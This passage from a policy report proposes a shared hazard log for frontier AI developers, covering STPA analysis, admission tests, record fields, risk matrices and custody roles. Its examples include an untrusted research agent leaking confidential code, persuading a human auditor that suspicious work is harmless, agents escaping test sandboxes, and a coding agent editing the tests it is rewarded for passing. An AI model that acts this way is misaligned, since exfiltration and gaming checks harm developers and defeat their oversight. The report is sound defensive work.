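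Logging conditions rather than capabilities has drawbacks. A company gives away much more by admitting that nobody would stop its model from leaking code than by writing that the model is good at programming. Developers have also built their safety policies around capability thresholds, so members would need to link those thresholds to the conditions in the log.

Describing conditions does help with some disputes over definitions. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers treat losing control of an AI system as a harm in itself, while more treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Both groups could accept an entry that begins "Operators cannot reliably stop the agent" and would disagree only about what to write under harm.

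### Where entries come from

In British defence, the first search for hazards is usually a workshop. ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), the Ministry of Defence's procedure, recommends a group because few people know about every kind of hazard, and discussion can bring up ones that even well-informed people overlook. The group works through prompts, which in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are words such as "no", "more" and "less" applied to each part of a design. If an AI agent must ask a person to approve risky actions, "no" suggests that the agent might act without asking, and "more" suggests that it might send so many requests that the person stops reading them.

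ASEMS warns that no single technique is likely to be enough and tells projects to consider a system's whole life, including maintenance, emergencies and disposal. For an AI developer, that would include training and testing, which is when all six cases that OpenAI disclosed occurred.

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are another source of entries. A worrying result should prompt an entry, but developers shouldn't leave a hazard out because of a reassuring result. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will have. Some of these results are published in system cards, so competitors can check whether they have the same problem. Incident reports are more concrete, because each one shows at least one way that harm can happen or nearly happen.

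Published taxonomies work best as a final check on a team's list of hazards. Researchers at MIT CSAIL and their colleagues found that even the most thorough framework they reviewed left out about 30% of the risks that appeared across all the frameworks, so a team should check its list against several.

Engineers also use methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which they ask how each component of a design could fail and what would follow. Khlaaf considers this method unsuitable for AI because it suits hardware that breaks randomly at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of how people designed it. An AI system can also do harm while every component works as intended.

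### Applying STPA to an AI agent

Developers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify hazards to enter in the log. Analysts treat a system, including the people who run it, as a structure of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then look for commands that could be unsafe and for missing feedback. Engineers already use STPA in aviation, rail and defence.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tries the method on a hypothetical agent much like the one above, taken from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. The agent is a model that may or may not be trustworthy, and it does research inside an AI company with access to sensitive code and the web.

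The analysis has four stages:

1. **Losses and hazards.** Mylius listed six losses that the company would want to avoid, such as stolen intellectual property, fines and lost productivity, and drew on a list of 18 hazards. The demonstration followed one loss, the theft of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside.
2. **The control structure.** This is a map of who or what can command whom, and what feedback comes back. It includes the developer who uses the agent, the team that maintains its safeguards, a human auditor, and other models that monitor the agent's work.
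3. **Unsafe commands.** For every command on the map, the analyst asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it when it would do harm, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or too short a time. If the safety team shuts the agent down too late, for example, the code may already have gone.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur.

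Several of the causes found in the fourth stage had little to do with the model itself. The safety team might detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown, because an important project is under way and security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers. A command to wipe the agent's memory might fail because of a software bug, and there might be no check to confirm whether the wipe had worked. The agent might persuade the auditor that suspicious work is harmless if no second person checks the auditor's decisions.

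Mylius argues that unstructured methods may miss such causes, and that dealing with them would strengthen the original safety case. The demonstration only partly supports this. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not ask another group to brainstorm about the same agent for comparison. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. An experienced security manager would probably have thought of commercial pressure anyway. The unconfirmed memory wipe is a more convincing example, because a workshop could easily skip such a dull detail.

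STPA takes time, although perhaps less than people think. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. For AI, Mylius proposes starting with one or two people and a single threat, and suggests that developers share their analyses and agree on common terms. A shared log would suit this, because one member could reuse another's map and check which causes applied to its own agents.

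The method has had little testing on more complicated systems. Barrett and colleagues used it to write prompts that help analysts find AI-specific causes of loss of control, but they concentrated on a simple system with one controller. They have not yet fully covered several agents working together or systems that modify themselves.

### What developers say about their own search

Developers' published safety frameworks contain little about how the companies find hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 32%. Most developers monitor two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and weapons. None commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk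 it does not already track. Mylius found mentions of expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting in some frameworks, but no systematic method.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in private. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Anthropic has replaced the version of its commitments that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Even so, a shared log can contain only the hazards its members find, so if they all search the same few areas, it will miss hazards elsewhere.

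NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, gives more detail than most about its list of hazards. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal repository that the company compiled from consultations, market data and several incident databases. The repository links hazards to the assets they affect, so product teams can see which hazards may apply to them.

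NVIDIA's risk analysis template separates some levels that other lists mix up. In the sample record, the hazard source is an adversarial prompt, the hazard is disinformation, and the controls include blocking toxic prompts and limiting the number of requests per user. NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to detect or predict. The sample score falls from 49 to 5 once the controls are in place. These figures are presumably illustrative, since no combination of the published ratings gives 49.

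Simkin and colleagues consider NVIDIA's repository suitable for a model with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, which NVIDIA was not developing at the time, they would add stress tests based on extreme but plausible scenarios. This suggests that a good list of known hazards would be a useful start for a shared log, but not enough on its own for the most advanced systems.

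### How much to let in

The simplest admission rule is to enter everything. British defence projects record every hazard they identify, which is manageable when the log covers one ship. A log for the whole AI field would have far more entries. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and found that authors often use different words for the same concern. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new categories from just nine more frameworks.

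Reviewing each of those 1,725 risks for an hour twice a year would take a developer about 3,450 hours, or roughly the annual work of two full-time employees. This rule includes every hazard anyone has thought of, but members would soon start skimming and could easily miss the important entries.

Entering only severe hazards would keep the log much shorter. With two to four areas per developer, many of them the same, it might have a few dozen entries. OpenAI and Meta already use a similar rule to choose which risks to track. According to Stelling and colleagues, they look for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Such a rule would leave out hazards that nobody yet knows how to measure, as well as slow-building harm that people could still reverse.

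Cohere, another developer, excludes nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI, partly because research on how likely they are is immature. Leaving hazards out of a hazard log for that reason would be a mistake, because members particularly need to discuss hazards that are poorly understood. It may still be a sensible reason for a developer not to test for them.

The rail suppliers' rule admits only hazards that are not obvious and need a control. It produced 94 live entries in about fifteen years, few enough for any company to review. But the rule would exclude the weapons-capable model, since every frontier developer knows about that hazard, even though members could usefully compare their controls for it. A better test for AI would be whether another member could learn something from the entry.

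### Where severity should begin

Even a broad log needs a minimum level of harm for entries, and researchers disagree about where to set it. Clymer and colleagues designed their safety case framework for catastrophes, which they define as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues question this cut-off using the example of goal misspecification, in which designers give a system an objective that does not match what they want. For instance, a coding agent rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to change the tests.

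Safety researchers already recognise goal misspecification as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether it counts as one only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or when it occurs in a superintelligent system that is scheming against people. They also ask who would decide.

A log can record lesser hazards while safety teams work on the worst ones first. There is a reasonable case for a high cut-off, because teams have limited time and some catastrophes would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Mylius also advises developers to deal with hazards of particular concern before they attempt full coverage. But these reasons concern the order in which teams work on hazards, and the log can still include the rest. An agent with a badly chosen goal has the same defect whether it is tidying a spreadsheet or running a chemical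 plant. If the log accepts the hazard only once it appears at the plant, members lose the chance to learn about it from the spreadsheet, where mistakes do little harm.

A high cut-off, such as thousands of deaths, would also exclude harms that most people would call serious. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased answers harm some groups, and rates the severity of this harm as "critical" because it could lead to physical or mental injuries to several people.

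A low severity threshold would suit a shared log. A hazard could qualify if it might credibly lead to death, serious physical or psychological injury, or major damage that is hard to reverse. Members should add up the harm across everyone the system affects. A chatbot that flatters its users may do most of them no harm, but among hundreds of millions of people it could seriously hurt some who are already unwell. Above the threshold, severity would determine only which entries members work on first. Members should agree on the threshold before they start logging hazards, because a company with an embarrassing hazard will be tempted to argue that it isn't severe enough to enter.

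### An admission test and a merging rule

The custodian, the body that runs the shared log, could ask four questions about each submission:

1. Does it describe a condition that another developer could check for in its own systems?
2. Could the condition credibly lead to harm above the threshold? Nobody has to show that it has already done so, or estimate a probability.
3. Could the condition exist at another member?
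4. Could another member learn something from the entry, such as a hazard it has overlooked or evidence about a control it uses?

If the answer to the first question is no, the custodian should ask the developer to rewrite the submission. If the answer to any of the others is no, the hazard stays in the developer's local log. If the custodian is unsure, it should admit the entry provisionally and consult the members. This may waste a little of their time, but wrongly rejecting an entry could leave several companies exposed to the hazard.

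To find duplicates, the custodian should compare the conditions and ignore differences in wording, cause or harm. If no system could have one condition without the other, they are the same hazard and belong in one entry. If each could exist alone, they need separate, linked entries. If one is a special case of the other, the narrower one belongs under the broader entry. The custodian should keep the original submissions so it can undo a mistaken merger.

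This rule will sometimes split a risk that a taxonomy treats as one. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) treats the leakage of sensitive information as one risk with four mechanisms, including memorisation and disclosure. But a model trained without personal data could still disclose a document that a user gave it, and a model without access to any user's documents could still repeat personal data from its training. The log would therefore have two linked entries, which is also practical because testers use different methods for each.

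Five invented submissions show how the test and the rule might work. In these examples, the log already contains the entry about an agent that can leak confidential code.

**"Our new model beats specialists in a virology exam."** This describes a capability rather than a hazard, so the custodian sends it back. The developer rewrites it as "A model that can give expert help with dangerous pathogens is available to unvetted customers". The custodian admits this version because, although every member already knows about the hazard, they can still learn from each other's evidence on refusal training and customer checks.

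**"Agents in our test environment can reach outside systems"** passes all four questions. It is separate from the confidential-code entry because a test agent with no secrets to leak may still reach the internet, and an office agent with permitted web access may leak code without escaping from a test. If another member later reports that a model broke out during a hacking evaluation, the custodian should add that incident to this entry.

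**"Nobody checks our auditor's decisions about suspicious agent work."** This is a missing safeguard, so the custodian adds it to the confidential-code entry as one reason a leak might not be stopped. If the same weakness could let an agent insert faulty code into a product, it should also appear in that hazard's entry.

The entry "Goal misspecification" fails the first question because it only names a category. The developer resubmits it as "A coding agent that earns rewards for passing tests can edit the tests". The result might be trivial in a spreadsheet, but customers could use the same agent to write software for medical devices, so the custodian admits the entry.

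**"Our assistant confuses two of a retailer's product codes."** The likely harm is a few wrong deliveries, and no other member has that customer, so this hazard stays in the developer's local log. If the developer later traces the mistake to a database tool that other companies' agents also use, it should submit the fault in the tool to the shared log as a new hazard.

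## Designing the record: fields, links and risk ratings

Once the custodian has accepted a hazard into the log, it has to record the hazard in a form that several companies can use. SMP11, the Ministry of Defence's procedure for hazard logs, published by ASEMS Online, suggests a structure in five parts.

| Part | What the project records | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The system, its scope of use, its safety requirements and the scales for rating risk | A research agent, its tools and its permitted tasks |
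| Accident data | Each accident, its severity, and the hazards and sequences of events that could cause it | A competitor obtains confidential code |
| Hazard data | Each hazard, its predicted probability, and either the action against it or the reason for taking none | The agent can send data outside without anyone stopping it |
| Statement of risk | The current risk class of the whole system, in a short statement that makes sense on its own | The risk is serious until the company blocks outgoing connections |
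| Journal | A history of the entries, with references to analyses and committee minutes | The safety team added the hazard on 3 March, after a test |

This structure assumes a single system. A shared log would cover dozens, so the description of the system has to move from the front of the log into each entry. Each developer should write its own statement of risk and keep it in its local log rather than the shared one, because nobody is accountable for the combined risk of five companies' products.

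In SMP11, a project describes its action against a hazard as one item in the hazard data, and controls have no part of their own. But the procedure also requires reports that show which hazards could lead to which accidents and which controls relate to each, and these are hard to produce from a single list of hazards.

### Why hazards, accidents and controls need separate tables

Suppose a developer keeps its log in a spreadsheet with one row for each hazard. One hazard is that an agent can send confidential code outside the company. This could cause several accidents. For example, a competitor might get the code, or a criminal might find a password in it and break into a customer's system. The developer's main control is to block unapproved outgoing connections. The block also controls a second hazard, that agents in a test environment can reach outside systems, so staff type a description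 of it into both rows.

An engineer then discovers that the block misses one type of traffic and updates the row about confidential code, but the row about test agents still describes a working control. The ETCS suppliers had a milder form of this problem when they typed a hazard's status into two places and the two entries came to differ.

A database avoids this by keeping hazards, accidents and controls in separate tables and recording the links between them. The block has one record, linked to both hazards. When the engineer changes that record, the software can list every hazard that depends on it. A spreadsheet of 50 hazards with four controls each would contain 200 descriptions of controls. If only 60 of those controls were different, each would appear in more than three rows on average. The defence ministry's own tool, Cassandra, can link any number of hazards to any number of accidents.

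Each link between a control and a hazard should also hold the evidence of how well the control works against that hazard. Refusal training, for example, may work well against requests for weapons instructions and badly against requests for help with fraud. If the evidence were kept in the record for refusal training, a reader might assume that it applied to both hazards.

Members should settle this structure before they enter anything. ASEMS Online warns that if the first entries define their hazards poorly, the need for a clear audit trail can make it very difficult to reorganise them later. Suppose the first entry in a shared log is "Agents exceed their permissions", and over a year it gathers eleven controls and six incidents. If the custodian then splits it into three hazards, someone has to decide where each control and incident belongs, and every citation of the old number in local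 logs and safety cases becomes ambiguous. Members could reduce this risk by trying out the structure on about ten hazards, then discarding those entries before the custodian issues any permanent numbers.

However, ASEMS Online warns that a log can become overloaded if it includes the relationships between hazards, accidents and safety requirements without a robust structure. This can make it hard to see whether anyone has dealt with the hazards.

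### What Crossrail's contractors recorded

Crossrail, the project that built a new railway under London, had many contractors entering hazards into one database. *Project Wide Hazard Record Process* (James, 2016) sets out the database's fields. Each contractor had its own area, and every hazard number began with the contract number, such as C124, so contractors could number their hazards independently without creating duplicates.

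The main record described the hazard, its causes and its consequences. It also named the part of the railway affected, the safety function that would be lost, and where the hazard had come from, such as a workshop. Other fields covered who was at risk (such as passengers, staff or the emergency services) and whether the hazard arose in normal running, maintenance or an emergency. Contractors also chose one or more codes from a list of 37 generic hazards, such as derailment caused by excessive speed. These codes let the safety team find similar hazards even when contractors had described them differently.

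Crossrail kept cause controls and consequence controls in separate sets of records. Cause controls make it less likely that the hazard leads to an accident, and consequence controls make the accident less harmful. For the agent with confidential code, blocking outgoing connections is a cause control. Quickly replacing any passwords in the stolen code is a consequence control, because it limits what a thief can do.

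Contractors rated the frequency and consequence of each accident from 1 to 5, before and after controls. In James's definitions, cause controls can lower only the frequency rating, and consequence controls only the consequence rating. A reviewer who saw a consequence rating fall from 5 to 3 could therefore look for the consequence control responsible, and object if there was none.

Each control had its own line, and contractors had to separate existing controls from further actions they proposed. A proposed action had an owner and could have a due date, which turned orange the week before and red afterwards. Crossrail also named an owner for each hazard, which British defence guidance avoids. The defence approach fits a shared AI log better because no single company can own a hazard that exists at five. Each company could still name someone in its local log to coordinate its own response.

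As the client, Crossrail could require every contractor to complete the same fields and use the same scales. The custodian of a shared AI hazard log would have to persuade its members to do this, which is a good reason to have few compulsory fields.

### Hazard numbers proposed for AI

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the software company Red Hat, is the closest published proposal for AI. It proposes adding a hazard log to the system card that a developer publishes with an AI system. The log would list potential harms identified before release, through exercises such as attempts to break the system's safeguards, with a probability score and a description of the safeguards for each hazard. The card would also list problems that the developer had fixed, and software would update the card automatically with each release.

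Each hazard would also get an identifier in the form ASH-2025-0023, where ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard". In the paper's invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the problem ASH-2025-0142, makes a safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and tells the chatbot to refer such questions to a doctor. The developer then publishes a new version of the card that lists the hazard and both changes.

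The paper doesn't describe a severity scale, a named owner for each safeguard or a test for closing a hazard. Without them, a reader of the example learns that the developer strengthened the filter, but not how often the trick still works or who would notice if a later update weakened the filter again.

Numbering is another weakness. An earlier paper from the same project, *Building Trust* (2024), proposed that a central, neutral body issue hazard numbers. No such body exists, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each developer issue its own. They concede that this could quickly lead to confusion and overlapping numbers. For example, two companies could each use ASH-2025-0142 for a different hazard. A shared log would solve this if the custodian issued the common numbers and members used a company prefix for their local ones, as Crossrail's contractors did.

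*Building Trust* also defines a hazard too narrowly for a shared log. Its definition covers only unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended design and scope. The developer writes that scope and can exclude problems it does not intend to fix. A report about an excluded problem would probably be closed as invalid. A weapons-capable model that answers questions as designed would not count as a hazard either.

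Red Hat has put some of these ideas into practice, and by June 2026 it listed seven system cards for its products. Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) for its customer assistant has a section on security flaws and safety hazards, but the section contains only problems that the company has fixed. Most entries describe the repair, such as upgrading a safety filter, but not the hazard. The entries are numbered 0001 to 0006, with 0004 missing without explanation. Elsewhere, the card discloses that the underlying model has had no safety alignment and may produce problematic outputs in response to specially crafted prompts. This is an open hazard, which a hazard log would record with a number, controls and owners.

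### The fields for an AI entry

The American military standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, requires a project's tracking system to record at least the hazards, the accidents they could cause, the risk ratings, the controls, the evidence that those controls reduce the risk, and each decision to accept a risk. It also requires projects to distinguish the controls they considered from those they selected. This distinction would be especially useful in a log shared by competitors, because one company could learn that another had tried a safeguard and rejected it.

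The list below combines those requirements with fields from SMP11 and Crossrail, and adds what AI systems need.

| Field | Reason for including it | Where members keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard number | Every company can cite the same hazard | Shared |
| Condition, in one sentence | Other developers can check whether it exists in their own systems | Shared |
| Capability it depends on | It connects the hazard to the thresholds in developers' safety policies | Shared |
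| Setting and people at risk | The same fault may be deadly in one use and harmless in another | Shared |
| Origin | A failed test is stronger grounds for concern than one engineer's worry | Type shared, details local |
| Causes | Different causes often need different controls | Shared, without instructions for an attack |
| Linked accidents, each with a severity | One hazard may have several outcomes | Shared |
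| Applicability table | Members can see which configurations have the hazard | Outline shared, exact settings local |
| Controls, including rejected ones | Members can compare what they have tried | Shared |
| Type of control | It shows whether a hazard depends entirely on people following rules | Shared |
| State of each control | Readers need to know if it is planned, working or broken | Shared |
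| Control owner | Someone has to answer for each control | Company shared, person local |
| Evidence for each control against this hazard | A control may work for one hazard and fail for another | Method and result shared, raw data local |
| Likelihood and its basis | A measured rate deserves more trust than a guess | Band or rate shared, full calculation local |
| Decision to accept the risk | Only the accountable company can make it | Local |
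| Journal | Readers can see who changed an entry, when and why | Both |

The type of control deserves its own field because some types are much more dependable than others. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks five types from best to worst: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, providing warnings, and using procedures and training. For the weapons-capable model, these might be trying to remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, alerting staff to suspicious conversations, and prohibiting misuse in the terms of service. The standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures and training for the two highest severity categories. The custodian could use this field to easily find any severe hazard whose only control is a rule that users may ignore.

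It will sometimes be hard to decide which information to share and which to keep local. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest openly sharing a system's design, evaluation methods and high-level hazards, while restricting exact attack prompts and filter thresholds to trusted channels. A shared entry could likewise report that a filter missed 30 of 1,000 role-play attacks, without including the prompts. Other members could then test their own filters against role play, whereas they would learn almost nothing from an entry that reported only that "some attacks succeed".

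A developer should be able to open an entry with only the condition, the setting and the origin, so that it can warn others before completing all sixteen fields. The other fields can start as "not yet assessed", which Crossrail used as the default for one of its optional fields. A blank would be ambiguous, as readers of the ETCS log's empty entries have found.

### Recording which systems have the hazard

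The ETCS log's grid of fifteen boxes would grow quickly for AI. An entry covering five developers, six model versions from each, four sets of tools, three levels of permission and three sets of safeguards would need 1,080 boxes.

Members can avoid most of this work by describing groups of configurations. The entry for the agent with confidential code might contain these invented rows.

| Model versions | Tools | Permissions | Safeguards | Status | Basis |
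|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, all since March | Command line and browser | Confidential code, any website | Traffic records that nobody reviews | Present | Test in October |
| Developer A, all since March | Command line | Confidential code, approved sites only | Network block | Present, controlled | 500 failed attempts to send data |
| Developer B, version 2 | Browser | No confidential code | None | Absent | Review of permissions |
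| Developer B, version 3 | Browser and command line | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not checked | None |

The first two rows cover the same models with different permissions, and only one set of permissions lets data out freely. A table that listed only model versions would not show this difference.

*Building Trust* suggests similar statuses for public hazard records: affected, unaffected, fixed and under investigation. A developer would give a reason for the status, such as having guardrails in place. But if a developer marks a system as unaffected because it has guardrails, readers may forget that the hazard will return when the guardrails fail. *MIL-STD-882E* is stricter and lets a project rate a hazard as eliminated only when the hazard is no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment are never enough for that rating. The table above therefore separates "absent"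 from "present, controlled".

The standard also lets a project rate the risk of a single event, such as a test, for the exact hardware and software in use. AI developers need this too, because an unreleased model in training may have tools or permissions that no customer will get. Each such configuration should have its own row, even if it exists for only a week.

### Rating a risk with a matrix

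Once members know which systems have a hazard, they have to decide how urgently to deal with it. Most industries use a risk matrix, a table that combines the frequency of an accident with its severity. Crossrail's matrix had five levels of each and rated every combination as negligible (N), tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (T), or intolerable (I).

| Frequency | 1: Very minor injury | 2: Minor injury | 3: Major injury | 4: One death | 5: Several deaths |
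|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: More than once a year | T | I | I | I | I |
| 4: Every 1 to 10 years | T | T | I | I | I |
| 3: Every 10 to 100 years | N | T | T | I | I |
| 2: Every 100 to 1,000 years | N | N | T | T | I |
| 1: Less often than every 1,000 years | N | N | N | T | T |

Suppose a cable fire in a station could kill one passenger about once in 50 years. The matrix puts this at frequency level 3 and consequence level 4, so the risk is intolerable. A less flammable cable might cut the frequency to once in 500 years (level 2), and better smoke extraction might reduce the consequence to a major injury (level 3). Either improvement alone would make the risk tolerable. Making both would lower the risk further, but the rating would still be "tolerable". The railway can't use the matrix to decide whether the second improvement is worth its cost, so the matrix can't replace the ALARP test.

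The levels are also very wide. According to James, the midpoint of Crossrail's highest frequency level is once every six months, yet that level's description mentions events that probably happen every day. A daily event is about 180 times as frequent as a twice-yearly one.

The American military standard uses letters for probability and numbers for severity. The figures below are examples from an appendix to its 2012 version. The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

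| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E: Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

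A "catastrophic" outcome involves at least one death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" outcomes include permanent partial disability and losses between $1 million and $10 million. A probability means little without a period or amount of use, so the project has to choose one, such as the life of one vehicle or a number of flight hours.

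### The case against risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

The military matrix shows how that can happen. Suppose one hazard has a 2 in a million chance of causing a $10 million loss. Its expected loss is $20, but the matrix rates the risk "serious" because the loss counts as catastrophic. Another hazard has a 9 in 10,000 chance of causing a $9 million loss. Its expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much, but its risk is rated only "medium". Both probabilities fall in level D, which covers a thousandfold range, and the $10 million loss is just large enough for the worse severity category.

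Cox found that risk matrices can perform worse than random choice when the more frequent accidents tend to be milder. AI hazards may well follow this pattern, since chatbots often make small mistakes while the worst accidents that researchers worry about have never happened. Cox also pointed out that ratings depend on subjective judgement, so two people may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Numerical scores can make these judgements look like measurements. NVIDIA, for example, multiplies three ratings to get a score out of 64, but a hazard rated 4 is not necessarily twice as severe as one rated 2.

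*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that a growing number of scientists, engineers and managers agree with Cox's criticism. It also explains that people like matrices because they are simple, look intuitive, and seem to offer a way forward when there is little or no data.

The usual defence of risk matrices is that they help busy people decide what to look at first. ASEMS's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for bringing the main risks to senior managers without swamping them with detail, and for judging the significance of a new safety concern once a system is in service. Cox's findings don't entirely refute this modest claim. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

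There is also some evidence that better design helps. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. Matrices were not always better than text, but people understood them better when the labels showed a geometric scale, on which each step multiplies the risk. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* reports that members of the public got 7 of 18 comparisons right with one design and 11 of 18 with another. If each comparison was between two risks, guessing would get about nine right. These participants were reading finished matrices, so the results don't show how well engineers would fill one in.

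A shared log could reasonably use a matrix to set the order of discussion at a meeting, but it should always store the estimates behind each rating and their basis, so that a reader can tell a $20 risk from an $8,100 one. No member should accept a risk just because a matrix rates it "tolerable". There is no agreed line between tolerable and intolerable AI risks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists agreed risk thresholds as a direction for research.

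### When the worst outcome is a catastrophe

Neither matrix can distinguish between very large accidents. A single death counts as catastrophic under the military standard, and Crossrail's top level is "multiple fatalities". A faulty medical chatbot and an engineered pandemic could therefore get the same severity rating.

Extending the severity scale solves part of the problem. A shared log could use five bands: serious injury but no deaths, 1 to 9 deaths, 10 to 999, 1,000 to 999,999, and a million or more. Members would also need to agree on equivalent levels for other kinds of harm, such as damage to essential services.

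In the top bands, however, severity outweighs any probability. Suppose a developer estimates that a hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If the estimate is wrong by up to a factor of 100 in either direction, which is quite possible for an event with no precedent, the true figure could be from one death in ten years to 1,000 deaths a year. Whether this hazard ranks above one that reliably kills two people a year therefore depends entirely on a guess. With the infinite severity that Feakins and colleagues discuss, even the smallest probability would put the hazard first.

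Ordinary software poses a similar problem. *MIL-STD-882E* does not let projects assess software by severity and probability alone, because the probability that a program will fail is difficult to determine and can't be estimated from past data. Projects instead combine severity with the software's degree of control, which ranges from acting alone, with no time for anyone to intervene, to having no effect on safety. The result determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software, but the standard makes clear that it is not a measure of risk.

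AI developers could adopt this idea for agents, since they can observe whether an agent needs a person's approval and whether anyone could stop it in time. It suits misuse poorly, because a chatbot that gives weapons instructions controls no equipment and only supplies information, so it would probably fall near the bottom of the control scale. For misuse, a better measure is how easily a stranger can get the dangerous help. The standard's most demanding checks also include analysing the program's code, and nobody can yet read a neural network in the same way.

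For the top two severity bands, members should leave probability out of the ranking. They could sort hazards by severity and, within each band, give priority to those with the fewest independent controls that have passed a test. Developers can count these controls, and the count changes as people add and test them. Each entry should still include probability estimates and the reasoning behind them, because disagreement between members may reveal an assumption that one of them has missed.

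The drawback of this ranking is that a far-fetched catastrophe, however weak the argument for it, would always outrank a likelier accident that could kill 500 people. The admission test offers some protection because it requires a credible route to harm. Members should also reserve some of their time for hazards in the lower bands.

### One hazard in two deployments

Likelihood remains useful for less extreme hazards, but members have to decide whose likelihood to record. Take the hazard "A model that invents facts writes hospital discharge notes that nobody checks". Suppose one note in 10,000 contains an invented dose that could kill, and one in 100 patients who receive such a note dies. That makes one death per million notes. If developer A supplies a small hospital and developer B supplies a large chain, they get very different ratings on Crossrail's scales.

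| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes a year | 5,000 | 2 million |
| Expected deaths | One in 200 years | Two a year |
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Frequency | 2 | 5 |
| Rating | Tolerable, if ALARP | Intolerable |

A single rating would be simple to read, but it would mislead one of the two companies. If A submitted the hazard and the log used A's rating, B might leave a deadly problem unfixed. If the log always used the worst rating, A would see an "intolerable" rating that doesn't match its own situation. After enough mismatches, A's staff might stop taking the ratings seriously.

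The probability score in *Blueprints of Trust* would also be the same for both deployments, even though B's patients face 400 times as many notes, because it measures how likely a hazard is for a given input.

Members should share one severity rating for each accident, but each developer should rate the likelihood itself, because it knows best how it uses the model. Severity is a property of the accident, so members can agree on it once. If a deployment can't lead to that accident, perhaps because a clinic's notes never mention medicines, the developer should record this in the applicability table.

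Companies that rate their own hazards may understate the risk. A developer that wants to avoid an expensive repair could rate the frequency as 2 when the evidence supports 4. To make this harder, each member could share its failure rate and how it was measured, such as one dangerous dose in 10,000 notes, based on a review of 50,000. It could keep its total number of notes in its local log, so that the custodian could compare rates without learning how much business each member has. If A reported one dangerous note in 10,000 and B one in a million, either B would have a safeguard worth copying or one of them would have measured badly.

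## Running the log: custody, access and protection for contributors

When two member companies report very different failure rates for the same hazard, someone has to ask how each measured its rate and correct the entry if either made a mistake. That person can't work for either company, because neither would want a competitor to edit its figures.

### Who writes and who reads

British defence projects put one administrator in control of the hazard log. Under SMP11, the procedure from ASEMS Online, only the administrator can add, edit or close a hazard. Everyone else with a genuine need can read the log, and safety auditors and regulators can inspect it.

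A shared AI log could follow the same rule with five roles.

| Role | Who could fill it | What they do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | A small staff that works for no member | Admits and edits entries, and changes their status | Accept a risk on a member's behalf |
| Contributor | Member companies and outside researchers | Submit hazards, corrections and evidence | Edit the log themselves |
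| Control owner | A named person at the company that runs the control | Reports whether the control is in place and how well it works | Hand the control to someone who hasn't agreed to take it |
| Reader | Safety and security staff, and others with limited access | Check their own systems against the entries | Use what they read for anything except safety |
| Independent assessor | An auditor whom the members don't control | Reads everything, including rejected submissions | Change an entry |

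If only the custodian can write to the log, it could easily fall behind. If six members each send ten changes a week and each change takes half an hour to check, the custodian has 30 hours of editing a week, in addition to answering questions. The software could show urgent warnings to members straight away, marked "unreviewed", and the custodian could edit them later. Contributors still couldn't alter existing entries.

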